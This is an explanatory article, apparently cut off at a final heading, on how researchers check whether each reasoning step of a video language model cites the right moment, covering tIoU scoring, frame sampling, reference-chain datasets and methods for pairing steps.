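# Checking whether each step of a video model's reasoning points to the right moment

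## Video reasoning chains and the times they cite

A video language model takes video frames and text as input and writes text. When someone asks it about a recording, it can answer directly, or it can first write out a chain of reasoning steps, each an observation or inference, and cite the times when the evidence appears. Readers can use those times to find the evidence in the video, and researchers can use them to check the chain step by step if someone has already marked where the evidence is.

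In an invented example, a fixed camera films a kitchen for three minutes, and the question is where the passport is when the taxi leaves. The options are the rucksack, the drawer, a coat and the taxi. Three steps lead to the answer. At 20–30 s a woman puts the passport in a blue rucksack. At 70–76 s a boy takes it out of the rucksack and drops it in a drawer. At 160–170 s the taxi pulls away outside the window with the drawer shut, so the answer is the drawer.

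### Spans and their overlap

A span is a stretch of video with a start time and an end time. The cited span is the one a model gives as its evidence, and the reference span is the one an annotator marked. Grounding means agreement between the two, usually measured by temporal intersection over union (tIoU), which is the time the two spans share divided by the time they cover together.

Suppose the model cites 72–80 s for the reasoning step about the boy, and the reference span is 70–76 s. The two spans overlap for 4 seconds (72–76 s) and together cover 10 seconds (70–80 s).

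tIoU = 4 / (8 + 6 − 4) = 0.4

A tIoU of 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical spans. Researchers often count a cited span as a hit if its tIoU reaches a threshold, commonly 0.3 or 0.5. The boy's step is a hit at 0.3 but a miss at 0.5. A low threshold can accept a span that hardly narrows the search. In an example from *V-STaR*, by Cheng, Hu and colleagues, a cited span of 0–56 s scores 0.44 against a reference of 24–49 s.

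### How a video reaches the model

Software first picks still frames from the recording at intervals. An encoder turns each frame into numerical units called tokens, and the language model processes these together with the question. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives a default of one frame per second and, at the higher resolution setting, 258 tokens per frame. At that rate, the kitchen video takes about 46,000 tokens and an hour of film takes over 900,000, not counting the sound.

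Developers limit the number of frames a model receives. *RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 models find moments in video and recorded how many frames each one received. Gemini-3-Pro received one frame per second. Qwen3-VL received two per second up to a limit of 768 frames, so its rate falls once a video passes 384 seconds, and an hour-long video gets one frame every 4.7 seconds. Several others received a fixed 32, 64 or 128 frames regardless of the video's length.

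The model's input must also indicate when each frame occurred. Some systems write the time as text before each frame (for GPT-5.5, Feng and colleagues used labels such as "Frame at 2.5s:"). Others gather all the times in one list, print the time onto the picture, or encode it in the position numbers that accompany the frame's tokens. *TimeLens* (2025) compared these schemes on a re-annotated version of QVHighlights, a standard set of videos with marked moments. Mean tIoU was 0.57 with a written time before each frame, 0.49 with position numbers, and 0.43 with the times in one list. Writing frame numbers instead of seconds before each frame lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.47.

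Qwen's developers made the same change between versions. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says they dropped position numbers because these grew very large and sparse in long videos, and because training needed footage at many different frame rates. Written times also become sparse in long videos. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) describes a setting with 448 frames and one timestamp for every two frames. In an hour-long video, those 224 timestamps would be about 16 seconds apart.

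Sampling limits how precisely any model can state a time. Suppose a model receives 32 frames of the kitchen video, one every 5.6 seconds starting at 0. Only the frame at 73.1 s falls inside the boy's action; the frames before and after it are at 67.5 s and 78.8 s. A model that interpreted all three perfectly could conclude only that the action began between the first and second frames and ended between the second and third. If it cites the whole span between the outer frames, its tIoU is 0.53. At one frame per second, the same reasoning gives 0.75. An event lasting half a second can fall between two frames and appear in neither.

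Sampling more frames per second improves accuracy only up to a point. *Moment-Video* (2026), a test on brief visual events, reports that Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 26.9% of questions correctly at one frame per second, 38.3% at five, and about 36% at eight and sixteen. In *FitAQA* (2026), a benchmark on fitness exercises, Qwen3.5-27B located errors best at four frames per second and did worse at eight. Two annotators for *Moment-Video* also examined the frames sampled for 300 questions. At eight frames per second, they found enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model. The open-weight models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those correctly, so missing frames cannot explain such high error rates.

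Some errors in cited times arise when the model turns what it has detected into a number. *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?* (2026) explains that most current models write a time as ordinary text, such as "from 52.0 to 63.0 seconds", generated token by token. Nothing in this procedure forces the digits to match the frames that shaped the answer. An older scheme divided every video into positions from 00 to 99, so each position in an hour-long film covers 36 seconds. Models can also write the digits incorrectly. *Temporal Weight Surgery* examined 489 times written by a base model where the true time was 1,000 seconds or later. In 273 of them, the model had in effect dropped a digit, writing something like 152.0 for 1,520.

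*Your VLM Already Knows When* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that detecting an event and stating its time are separate abilities. Its method, which requires no retraining, asks a model whether the event appears in each clip of the video, yes or no. Across four models, this raised the share of hits at 0.5 by 28 to 50 percentage points compared with asking the same models to write the times directly. A wrong timestamp is therefore weak evidence that a model missed the event.

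### Chains of thought, and three ways to cite a time

In chain-of-thought, a model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer. A prompt alone can elicit this. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) prints two prompts. One asks only for an answer, and the other tells the model to think "as if you were a human pondering deeply" and then answer. A language model generates each word from the text before it, so the written steps can influence the answer, but whether they do in a given case has to be tested.

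Reasoning about video is harder to check than reasoning about text. A model reasoning about a document can quote the passage it uses, as Nagrani, Menon and colleagues point out in *MINERVA*, and a person or another model can compare the quotation with the source. A step that relies on video frames has to describe them in words, and it needs a time so that a reader can find them. *MINERVA* contains 1,515 questions with hand-written reasoning traces, which average four timestamps each. One question is how many times the ball changes hands in the basketball play that takes a team to 52 points. The trace places the play at 07:07–07:19, the changes of possession at 07:09, 07:12 and 07:13–07:14, and the basket at 07:16. A reader can verify the answer, three, by watching those twelve seconds.

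Models cite times in three ways. The first is to put timestamps or frame numbers into the reasoning. VideoChat-R1, for example, is prompted to include specific timestamps or time ranges in the analysis in its thought process; *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (Shu, De Min and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompt. In the kitchen example, such a chain would contain a line like "at 70–76 s the boy moves the passport to the drawer". Each time is attached to a particular statement, which is necessary for checking single steps.

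A model may instead cite its evidence once, alongside the answer, as in "the drawer, 70–76 s". The prompt for VideoChat-R1.5 asks for the time periods on which the model bases its answer. *Video-R2* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to think in flowing prose without lists, then answer, then give the timestamps of the frames "without which the question cannot be answered". Both formats allow several times, but neither shows which reasoning step each time supports.

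The third way is to crop a segment and watch it again over several turns. VideoZoomer starts with a video at a low frame rate and can request a segment at a higher rate, up to 16 frames per request. For the passport, it might request 65–80 s at one frame per second, receive 15 new frames, and then answer or request more. In a worked example from *FrameThinker* (2025), the question is about 0:13. The model looks up the frame number for that time, then gathers the visual evidence over further turns. Google now offers an "agentic" mode on some Gemini models that loads parts of a video on demand in much the same way.

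A request for specific frames is a more reliable record than a written timestamp because the system did fetch those frames. But it does not show that the model used them, and Shu and colleagues cite several works in which answers were not based on the retrieved clips. The record may also be hard for outsiders to interpret. Google's sample response lists each load with an identifier and a signature, but no start or end time.

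### Four things that can come apart

A chain about the passport can succeed or fail on four points: whether the answer is right, whether the statement in a step is true, whether the step cites the right moment, and whether the answer depends on that moment. People tend to infer the later points from the earlier ones, but none of these inferences is safe.

A video model can give the right answer even when one of its reasoning steps is false. Suppose the model writes that the boy takes the passport out of the woman's coat and puts it in the drawer. He actually took it from the rucksack, so the step is false, but "the drawer" is still the correct answer. A random guess among four options would also be correct a quarter of the time. Nagrani and colleagues list chance, bias in the wording and the elimination of other options as ways to reach a right answer without carrying out the key steps.

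Suppose the model correctly states that the boy moves the passport from the rucksack to the drawer, but cites 20–30 s, when the video shows the woman packing. The tIoU between the cited span and the reference span is 0. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) documents a milder form of this error in Gemini, on simple clips of blinking and bouncing objects. Gemini reported the right events in the right order, but its times were off by more than a second.

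Suppose next that the model cites exactly 70–76 s, but the passport is also visible at 100–110 s, when the woman opens the drawer for a spoon. The model may have taken its answer from that later moment, or guessed it because people keep passports in drawers. In either case, the answer stays the same when 70–76 s is cut from the video. The citation is accurate, but the reader can't learn from it where the answer came from. Reliance is the extent to which the answer depends on the frames in the model's cited span. Shu and colleagues test for it by deleting those frames.

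Meeting a later one of the four does not imply meeting the earlier ones, either. A model could cite 100–110 s, which misses the reference span, and still depend on that part of the video.

Each property needs its own check. An answer key shows whether the answer is right. To check the statement, a person or another model must compare it with the video or a trusted description of the video. Checking the cited moment requires a reference time span, and checking dependence on the video requires an experiment that changes the video but keeps the question the same.

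### From one span per answer to one span per step

The subject grew out of grounded video question answering, in which a system must both answer a question and locate the evidence. For *TVQA*, Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018) collected 152,545 questions about clips of 60 to 90 seconds from six television series. The workers who wrote the questions also marked the start and end of the part of the clip needed to answer each one. *TVQA* left finding that part to later work. For *TVQA+*, Lei, Yu and colleagues (2019) had workers tighten the spans for one of the series to an average of 7.2 seconds, and proposed a measure that scores the answer and the time span together.

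Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, built NExT-GQA by adding 10,500 time labels to an existing set of questions. They wanted to test whether models based their answers on the relevant part of the video or on chance associations in the wording and scenery. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) describes NExT-GQA's main score as counting an answer only if it is correct and its one cited segment overlaps sufficiently with the labeled time. Models have answered correctly far more often than they have located the evidence.

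One reference span per answer suits a question with one decisive moment, but it doesn't check each step of a chain. If the reference for the passport is 70–76 s, a model can misplace the woman's packing and the taxi's departure without penalty. If the reference runs from 20 to 170 s to include all three events, only 26 of its 150 seconds contain the evidence, and a model can match it perfectly without locating any of the events. Listing three separate spans for the whole answer is better, but a model can still swap them. A chain that puts the woman's packing at 70–76 s and the boy's action at 20–30 s cites the right set of times but gets two of its three steps wrong.

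Newer work therefore attaches times to reasoning steps. *VTI-CoT* (2026) identifies the video segments that correspond to each step and uses them as training material, on the grounds that text-only chains leave out this evidence. *TimeThink* (2026) treats a chain as a sequence of steps, with the model inspecting specific intervals at each one. During training, it scores both the times cited in each step and the final answer.

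## Making reference chains with a time for every step

To check a model's chain step by step, researchers need to compare it with a reference chain, which lists the steps that lead to the answer and gives each one a reference span. The reference chain for the passport question has three steps: the woman packs at 20–30 s, the boy moves the passport at 70–76 s, and the taxi leaves at 160–170 s.

Making a reference chain involves choosing a video, writing a question that depends on several moments in it, splitting the solution into steps, marking a time span for each step and checking the result. Research teams divide this work differently between people and software, which largely determines how many chains a team can make and what kinds of mistakes the chains contain.

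### Choosing the video and the question

Most online video is a poor source of chains. Nagrani and colleagues found that many videos have simple storylines, few shots or one person talking throughout, so for *MINERVA* they looked instead to short films, sports and board games, cooking and travel videos, and a small share of science lectures. For *VRBench*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 14 people score over 10,000 YouTube videos from 1 to 10 for the coherence and richness of the plot, and kept the 960 that scored 7 or more, which average 1.6 hours. Their guidelines exclude golf and motor racing, where too little changes on screen, and compilations of unrelated clips.

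The question must then need more than one moment. Nagrani and colleagues told their annotators that neither a few frames nor common sense should be enough to answer it. They also gave the questions to language models without the video and removed the questions on which the models agreed. On the final set, four models that saw only the question and its five options scored between 19% and 23%, about the 20% expected from guessing. For the successor dataset, *Minerva-Ego*, Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues (2026) repaired most such questions instead of dropping them, because the wording had usually revealed too much.

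Another problem with long videos is that an annotator can write every question about one short scene. Yu and colleagues sorted questions by how much video they draw on, and allowed at most four per video in the shortest band, for questions that draw on less than 15 minutes.

### Chains written by people

*MINERVA* is the main example of chains written entirely by hand. Two annotators who know the subject, such as the rules of basketball, each watch a video and write five questions, with answers, wrong options and a full solution. A senior reviewer then makes any final changes. In the early months a second annotator also reviewed the work, but Nagrani and colleagues dropped this stage as the annotators improved.

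The solutions are free text and average 92 words. Nearly all of them (99.6%) contain at least one timestamp, but the annotators added times where they seemed useful, not at every step. Each question also comes with simpler sub-questions, 2.7 on average, which give the solution a structure that the free text lacks. A sub-question usually covers one step, and has its own answer and a list of the earlier sub-questions it depends on.

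*Minerva-Ego*, which uses first-person kitchen videos, comes closer to giving a time for every step. Its 1,160 solutions have numbered steps and an average of 6.3 timestamps each, compared with four in *MINERVA*. One question is which object the cook touches third after fetching the oil and opening a drawer. The answer is the knob, and the solution has five steps, at 12:56, 12:58, 13:04, 13:05 and 13:06. However, the written rule requires only one timestamp per solution, and some steps have none.

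Nagrani and colleagues checked *Minerva-Ego* by having a second group answer the questions. A third group reviewed the questions the second group got wrong and corrected the question, options or solution where needed. This is a good way to find ambiguous questions and wrong answers, but a weaker check on the times, because the third group doesn't review a solution with a misplaced timestamp if the second group answers correctly.

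### Chains drafted by a model and rewritten by people

For *VRBench*, software first cut each video into segments, captioned them, and transcribed and translated the speech. GPT-4o then used the captions and subtitles to write six draft questions with reasoning steps, so any error in the captions or subtitles could pass into the drafts. Yu and colleagues gave 67 graduate students the videos, with the drafts only as hints. The students wrote eight to ten questions per video and marked a start and end time for each step. Ten reviewers checked the annotations and returned any that broke the rules. The finished set has 8,243 questions with 25,106 timed steps, or about three per question.

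Yu and colleagues report two agreement figures, but neither shows how precise the spans are. The first is a reliability of 0.82 for the scores people gave to candidate videos. The second is 95% agreement between annotators, but reviewers inspected finished annotations and sent faulty ones back, so the figure is closer to an acceptance rate than to a test of whether two people working separately would mark the same start and end.

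*Towards Temporal Compositional Reasoning in Long-Form Sports Videos* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses models for more of the writing in SportsTime, its dataset of team sports. Sports experts designed question templates, and a language model filled them in for each video and proposed the evidence. Annotators then checked the format, times and clarity, and the experts checked the rules and tactics. This produced over 50,000 timed steps for 14,326 questions. Reviewing drafts is much faster than writing from scratch, but reviewers may miss small errors in a plausible draft.

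### Chains derived from a graph

*V-STORM* (Jiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of work by first building a structured record of what is in the video, then generating questions and chains from that record.

The record is a graph. Software divides the video into segments, detects objects on selected frames, and tracks each object through the segment. It then builds a small graph for each frame, with the objects as nodes and the spatial relations between them as edges. The software merges these frame graphs into one graph per segment, then joins the segment graphs into a graph of the whole video wherever it can match objects with high confidence. An index links every event in the final graph to the frame-level observations behind it.

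In the kitchen video, the graph would have nodes for the woman, the boy, the passport, the rucksack and the drawer. The passport would be in the rucksack after 30 s and in the drawer after 76 s, with the boy's action connecting the two. To make a chain, a program picks a path through connected objects and events, such as the packing followed by the boy's action. A language model words the path as a question, reasoning steps and an answer, but the times come from the graph. For the wrong answer options, the program picks things from the graph that are in the video but do not fit the evidence. Finally, a video language model compares each sample with the frames at the cited times and rejects it if they do not match.

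The last check filters out many incorrect samples. When people audited 400 training samples, they judged 73.8% correct before filtering and 95.0% after. For questions that combine several observations, accuracy rose from 64% to 94%. If the audits are representative and the filter only removes samples, it discarded at least 22% of all samples and 32% of those that combine observations. So the filter removes a larger share of the longer chains, which are the most useful for testing reasoning.

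Jiao and colleagues also audited the graph itself. Accuracy was 92% for objects, 88% for relations, 91% for segment graphs and 95% for whole-video graphs. They take this as evidence that errors do not build up from stage to stage. But a chain relies on all four stages, and if their errors were independent, only about 70% of chains would have no errors (0.92 × 0.88 × 0.91 × 0.95). That is close to the 73.8% found before filtering, though the match could be a coincidence.

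An error rate of 5% leaves about 13,000 faulty samples among the 260,000 used for training, which may be tolerable for that purpose. Eight trained experts inspected every sample in the benchmark of about 3,300 questions used to test models.

Perception errors disappear if the makers already know what happens in the video. *Learning Transferable Temporal Primitives for Video Reasoning via Synthetic Videos* (2026) uses computer-generated videos, whose generator records every event to the millisecond. One model uses this timeline to write the reasoning, and a second model checks the order and times against it. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) describes a stricter method for some of its data. Each question comes with a small program that produces the steps, their times and the links between them when run on the known scene. The videos are less realistic, because the method needs a complete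 description of the scene and nobody has one for ordinary footage.

For real videos without such records, the same work uses automatic labels. A detector finds the named object on one frame, and the span becomes a fixed window around that frame. The window covers about 6% of the clip, which would be 11 seconds of the kitchen video, however long the event lasts. In an audit of 100 of these chains, the detector's box was on the right object in only 70% of steps. 92 of the chains contained only observations such as "Where is the white dog?", so they had times but hardly any reasoning.

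*VTI-CoT* also uses a fully automatic pipeline, citing manual annotation as too expensive. Its model is given the correct answer before writing the reasoning. This guarantees that the chain reaches the correct answer, but some steps may merely rationalize it.

The table compares four of the datasets described here. The last column is a judgment based on how the makers built each dataset.

| Dataset | Questions | Average video | Steps per question | Origin of the times | Main risk |
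|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA, by Nagrani and colleagues | 1,515 | 12 minutes | 2.7 (sub-questions) | People | Steps without a time |
| VRBench, by Yu and colleagues | 8,243 | 1.6 hours | 3.0 | People | Spans that are too wide |
| SportsTime, by Cao and colleagues | 14,326 | 18 minutes | About 3.5 | Model, revised by people | Draft errors that reviewers miss |
| V-STORM, by Jiao and colleagues | About 263,000 | Short to medium | Varies with the path | Object detector and tracker | Wrong objects or relations |

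### How fine a step is

Whoever makes the chain has to decide what counts as one step. The boy's action at 70–76 s could be one step or two, with the boy taking the passport out at 70–72 s and dropping it in the drawer at 74–76 s. If the reference has two steps and a model writes one, citing 70–76 s, its tIoU with each reference step is 2/6, or 0.33, which is a hit at a threshold of 0.3 and a miss at 0.5. With a single reference step, the same citation would have a tIoU of 1.

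Nagrani and colleagues required every step to be necessary, so that leaving any one out would make the question impossible to answer. This discourages padding, but it doesn't settle how far to split an action, since taking the passport out and dropping it in the drawer are both necessary. Yu and colleagues let reviewers merge steps that are too similar, but their quality grades are higher for questions with five or more steps, which gives annotators a reason to split actions.

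A reference chain is also only one way to reach the answer. A viewer who missed the boy's action could still see the passport in the open drawer at 100–110 s. Yu and colleagues also asked reviewers to judge whether a different set of steps could lead to the answer, and reserved the top grade for questions where none could. Questions with lower grades stayed in the dataset, so a model can reason correctly about some of them using steps that differ from the reference chain.

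### Steps that have no moment of their own

The last step of the passport chain is an inference. The boy put the passport in the drawer and nobody took it out, so it is still there when the taxi leaves. An annotator could give this step the span where the boy puts the passport away, the span where the taxi leaves, or everything from 70 to 170 s. Each is defensible, so a model that chose a different span from the annotator would lose points unfairly.

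Steps about things that did not happen are even harder to time. One *MINERVA* question asks why a gravedigger pulls a gun on a man in a khaki suit. The answer is that he wants to save two strangers, and the solution's evidence that they are strangers is that he never interacts with them anywhere in the video. Only the whole video supports that step, and Nagrani and colleagues print it without a time.

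Papers differ on whether every step needs a time. Yu and colleagues let annotators omit the time if a step describes a hypothetical or predicted event that never occurs in the video. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* gives times to the observable steps of a prediction but not to its outcome. Cao and colleagues attach a timestamp or a span to every step. If the scoring skips steps without a time, leaving pure inferences untimed seems sounder, because a forced time gives no information about where the evidence is.

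### Evidence that appears twice

Broadcast sport often includes replays, so the same event can appear more than once in a video. In another *MINERVA* example, the question is how many passes a hockey team made before its first goal. The annotator watched the play at 00:31–00:43 and counted two, then watched the replay at 00:44–00:47 and saw the puck bounce off another player's stick, which made three. The replay is the better evidence, although the event happened earlier. A model that cited either time would be pointing to the right event.

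One remedy is to allow only questions with a single possible target. *RVG-Bench* follows this rule. After a model filtered its candidate questions, human reviewers found that 97.9% of the remaining ones met it. The rule suits a benchmark that asks for one moment per question, but it's harder to apply to chains because every step would need unique evidence. In *Video-CoM*, Rasheed, Zumri and colleagues (2025) instead mark all the segments that would be valid for a step. This is fairer to the model but takes more work, since someone has to search the rest of the video for repeats.

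### Where an event begins and ends

A *MINERVA* question about baking depends on how long a woman kneads dough. According to the solution, she starts mixing with a spoon at 01:11, switches to her hands at 01:21 and stops at 02:40. The annotator included the mixing with a spoon and got 89 seconds. Someone who thinks kneading requires hands would get 79. The tIoU between these two spans is 0.89, so the disagreement hardly matters here, but the same ten-second difference would lower the tIoU much more for a short event.

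Dataset makers choose very different tolerances. Yu and colleagues accept up to a minute of slack in the span for a step. That is reasonable for a viewer looking for a scene in a 1.6-hour film, but too loose for strict scoring. If an annotator added a full minute around the boy's six-second action, a model that cited the action perfectly would have a tIoU of 6/66, or 0.09. Cao and colleagues mark steps with a single time or a span of a few seconds, because the decisive events in sport are brief. They contrast this with the spans in *VRBench*, which they describe as often minutes long.

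Some pipelines avoid the question by using a coarse grid. Rasheed and colleagues cut each video into segments of equal length and record the segment number, and *CaST-Bench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, converts its times to whole seconds. Annotators agree more often when they use a grid, but a grid can't record anything shorter than its spacing.

### How closely people agree

The best evidence on human precision comes from *RVG-Bench*. Feng and colleagues took 200 of its questions and had two people independently mark the target for each. The mean tIoU between the two people was 0.737, and their mean tIoU against the reference was 0.653.

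| Comparison | Mean tIoU | Hits at 0.3 | Hits at 0.5 | Hits at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person against the other | 0.737 | 80.0% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| People against the reference | 0.653 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 55.5% |

The hit rates show two kinds of disagreement. For 20% of the questions, the two people's spans had a tIoU below 0.3, which usually means that they picked different moments or differed greatly on how much to include. For another 17.5%, the tIoU was between 0.5 and 0.7, so they had found the same event but marked its boundaries differently. Another 2.5% fell between 0.3 and 0.5. For the other 60%, the tIoU was at least 0.7, and given the other figures, it must have averaged at least 0.90.

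The two people also agreed with each other more than with the reference, possibly because of how Feng and colleagues made it. A Gemini model proposed the times, a newer Gemini model refined them, and one graduate student reviewed each question. The reviewers removed 24.4% of the candidates and corrected the boundaries of 12.7% of those they kept, but they may have left many slightly wrong boundaries unchanged. Reviewers of other datasets drafted by models could do the same.

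A tIoU of 1 is therefore not a sensible target. A model that averaged 0.65 on these questions would be as close to the reference as a careful person. One that scored far above 0.74 would be reproducing details of the reference that people disagree on. Current models score lower. The best of the 22 that Feng and colleagues tested averaged 0.496 on the full benchmark.

These figures do not apply directly to reference chains, because *RVG-Bench* marks one target span per question. Even for multi-step questions, it marks only the final target, not the events that lead to it. People scored lower on multi-step questions (0.524) than on single-step ones (0.685), partly because they first had to work out what to look for.

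An annotator marking a written step has an easier task because the text already names the event. The closest comparison in *RVG-Bench* is the questions about what happens just before or after a stated event. People scored 0.856 against the reference on these, though with only 20 questions.

However, two factors make agreement on chains harder. First, steps are often shorter than the targets in *RVG-Bench*, which average 9.5 seconds, and the same timing difference lowers tIoU more on a shorter span. Shifting a nine-second span by one second gives a tIoU of 0.8, while the same shift on a two-second span gives 0.33. Second, people can disagree on any step in a chain. If two people matched on each step as often as they did on these questions (77.5% of the time at a threshold of 0.5), and the steps were independent, they would match on all three steps of a chain only 47% of the time.

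## Extracting a model's steps and pairing them with the reference

A model writes its reasoning as ordinary text, so an evaluator cannot compare it directly with a reference chain. The evaluator first has to prompt the model for times, then extract the steps and times from its response, then match each step to a reference step. How the evaluator does each of these can change the score, even when the model's reasoning stays the same.

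### Asking for the times

Some prompts don't mention times. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask models only for "a step-by-step solution to the given question" in *VCR-Bench*, a test of step-by-step reasoning about video. In the responses they print, a Gemini model gives a time for each of the two races it describes, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B explains where a cat sits without giving a time. When a time is missing, an evaluator can't tell whether the model couldn't identify it or left it out because the prompt didn't request it.

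A prompt can also request a time inside each step. *ASSEMBLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for answering questions about long videos, first has a model turn the video into a catalog of descriptions, each with an identifier and a time interval. A second model reads the catalog and cites identifiers in its rationale, and software looks up the times. This prevents the second model from dropping a digit from a time, but limits it to the intervals in the catalog.

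The third option is to request the times after the answer. A language model generates text in order, so a time it writes after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. The times may mark the frames that shaped the answer, or the model may have picked them to fit what it already said. A model that guessed "the drawer" could still correctly cite 100–110 s, when the drawer is open and the passport is visible.

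Times inside the steps are better evidence because the model can use them in its later reasoning, but it may still write them after it has formed an answer. For example, the *ASSEMBLE* system makes five model calls per question. The first call plans the work and appears to return a provisional answer. The last call receives that plan as input and writes the rationale and its citations.

### Turning text into times

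Models write the same time as "70 seconds", "1:10" or "00:01:10", and a parser that expects seconds may reject "1:10" or read it as 1.1. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4o to extract final answers and instruct it to convert "1 minute 30 seconds to 2 minutes 30 seconds" to [90, 150]. A language model can handle more formats than fixed rules, but it may also fix a malformed time by guessing.

If a time remains unreadable, the evaluator can count it as a miss or drop the question. Suppose 60 of 100 answers meet the standard and another 20 have unreadable times. The score is 60% if the unreadable ones count as misses and 75% if the evaluator drops them.

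Wu and colleagues keep every question in the count and treat an answer as grounded if it is correct and at least half of its citations overlap a reference span, however briefly. They remove duplicate citations, ignore identifiers that do not exist, and count an answer with no valid citation as ungrounded. Removing duplicates makes the test stricter, since a model that cites one right entry twice and two wrong entries once each would otherwise pass with two out of four, but fails with one out of three. Ignoring invalid identifiers makes it more lenient, since a model that cites one right entry and three invented ones passes with one out of one.

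A single timestamp has no length, so its tIoU with any span is 0, even if it falls in the middle of the event. The evaluator could widen the point into a span, but then the score depends mostly on how much they widen it. If a model cites 73 s for the boy's action at 70–76 s, adding one second on each side gives a tIoU of 0.33, adding three gives 1, and adding five gives 0.6. Checking only whether the point falls inside the reference span avoids this problem, but the result is not comparable with the tIoU of models that cite spans.

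Some models split one event into fragments, such as 70–72 s and 74–76 s. *Video-HolmesV2* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of films and series with evidence in both picture and sound, merges cited spans that are close together. If the reference span is 70–76 s, merging raises the tIoU from 0.33 for each fragment to 1. Merging suits a list of evidence for a whole answer, but in a chain it could join two separate steps that happen in quick succession.

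Finally, a model may give no time for a step. If it writes three steps and gives times for only two, and both are hits, it scores 100% when missing times are skipped and 67% when they count as misses. Skipping them rewards a model for citing only the easy moments. It seems fairer to count a missing time as a miss whenever the reference step has a time, and to exempt steps whose reference is a pure inference with no time.

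### Pairing the steps

The simplest method pairs steps in order, the model's first step with the reference's first, and so on. It works only if the model divides its reasoning exactly as the annotator did. Suppose the model adds an opening step, "the woman enters at 5–10 s", and then gives all three passport steps with perfect times. Pairing in order compares her entrance with the packing, the packing with the boy's action, and the boy's action with the taxi, so all three pairs have a tIoU of 0.

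A one-to-one assignment avoids this. Software scores every possible pair, then chooses the combination with the highest total, using each step at most once. Wei and colleagues do this with a score based on timing. However, pairing by time can hide a swap. If a model exchanges the times of the woman's packing and the boy's action, the software pairs each cited span with the reference span it matches, and both times look perfect.

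Wei and colleagues add a language model that compares the meaning of the evidence, which should catch the swap. But it compares meaning only where the times overlap, so a correct description with the wrong time gets no credit. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model described an event incorrectly or gave the wrong time for it.

Wei and colleagues also penalize omissions lightly. A cited span with no partner scores zero, but a reference span with no partner lowers only the meaning score, so precision counts more than recall. A model that cites one of four reference spans perfectly and describes it correctly gets 1 for timing and 0.625 for meaning, or 0.81 on average. They argue that some of the clues are often enough to answer the question. This scoring is reasonable for a list of clues, but too generous for a chain in which every step is necessary.

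The third method asks a language model to judge whether each reference step appears in the response. This method handles rewording and different numbers of steps best, but the judge can confuse similar events, such as someone opening the drawer twice.

| Change in the model's chain | Pairing by order | One-to-one assignment by time | Judge comparing meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges two steps | Later pairs are off by one | One reference step has no partner | Both steps can match |
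| Splits a step | Later pairs are off by one | One part has no partner | Each part may count as a match, or neither |
| Skips a step | Later pairs are off by one | Only that step has no partner, if the software rejects poor pairs | Only that step is missing |
| Reorders steps | Compares the wrong steps | Not noticed | Not noticed unless the judge also checks order |

A merged step can have low tIoU even when it is paired correctly. If a model covers the packing and the boy's action in one step and cites 20–76 s, a judge can match that step to both reference steps, but its tIoU is only 0.18 with the first and 0.11 with the second.

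The most informative way to check times is probably to hide them from the judge, let it pair steps by meaning, and then calculate how much the times in each pair overlap. If the model swapped the times of two steps, both then appear as true statements with wrong times.

### Precision and recall for steps

*VCR-Bench* pairs a model's steps with reference steps by meaning. It has 1,034 questions about 859 videos, with an average of 3.9 reference steps per question. A Gemini model drafted the reference steps and people checked them. About 68% are perception steps, which describe something visible, and the rest are reasoning steps, which draw a conclusion.

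GPT-4o splits each response into steps, sorts them into the same two types, and marks each one as correct, incorrect or redundant. In a separate pass, it identifies which reference steps appear in the response. These judgments are used to calculate three scores.

Recall = reference steps found in the response / all reference steps

Precision = correct steps / (correct steps + incorrect steps)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

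Recall falls when the model leaves something out, and precision falls when it writes something false. Both measures exclude redundant steps. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

In one example, the model has to count the explosions in a video. The reference has three steps, which are an explosion at 1:17 (77 seconds), another at 7:29 (449 seconds), and the total of two. OpenAI's o1 model reported explosions at about 66, 75 and 452 seconds and answered three. The judge rejected the one at 66 seconds for being more than three seconds off, accepted the other two, and rejected the conclusion. Two of the model's four steps were therefore correct, and they matched two of the three reference steps, giving a precision of 2/4, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.57. The instructions that Qi and colleagues print for the judge don't mention a three-second tolerance, so the judge may have added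 it.

Another example shows that steps without times can raise a model's precision. The question asks when a man shoots several baskets, and the reference answer is 13–54 s. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote eight steps, and the judge marked five as correct. Three of the five were plans, such as looking for moments when the player shoots, and the other two described the action without a time. All three steps that stated a time were wrong. In another response, the judge marked a similar plan, to watch the video carefully, as redundant. Excluding the three plans as redundant here would have lowered precision from 5/8 to 2/5.

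The results show the same effect on a larger scale, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The table gives percentages for five of the 19 models.

| Model | Perception recall | Perception precision | Reasoning recall | Reasoning precision | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 52.4 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 46.2 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 50.5 |
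| LLaVA-Video-7B | 11.1 | 95.7 | 33.1 | 52.0 | 27.3 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 6.9 | 98.4 | 26.1 | 61.3 | 21.2 |

On average, models had a lower F1 for perception (33.5) than for reasoning (42.5). Their perception scores were low because they left out most of the observations in the reference. For 18 of the 19 models, precision was higher on perception steps than on reasoning steps, so what the models said they saw was more often right than what they concluded. They may have missed some of the omitted observations, but they may have seen others and not written them down, since the prompt didn't tell them how much detail to give. The lower F1 therefore may not support Qi and colleagues' conclusion that extracting visual information is the main bottleneck.

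### The StreamRecall cascade

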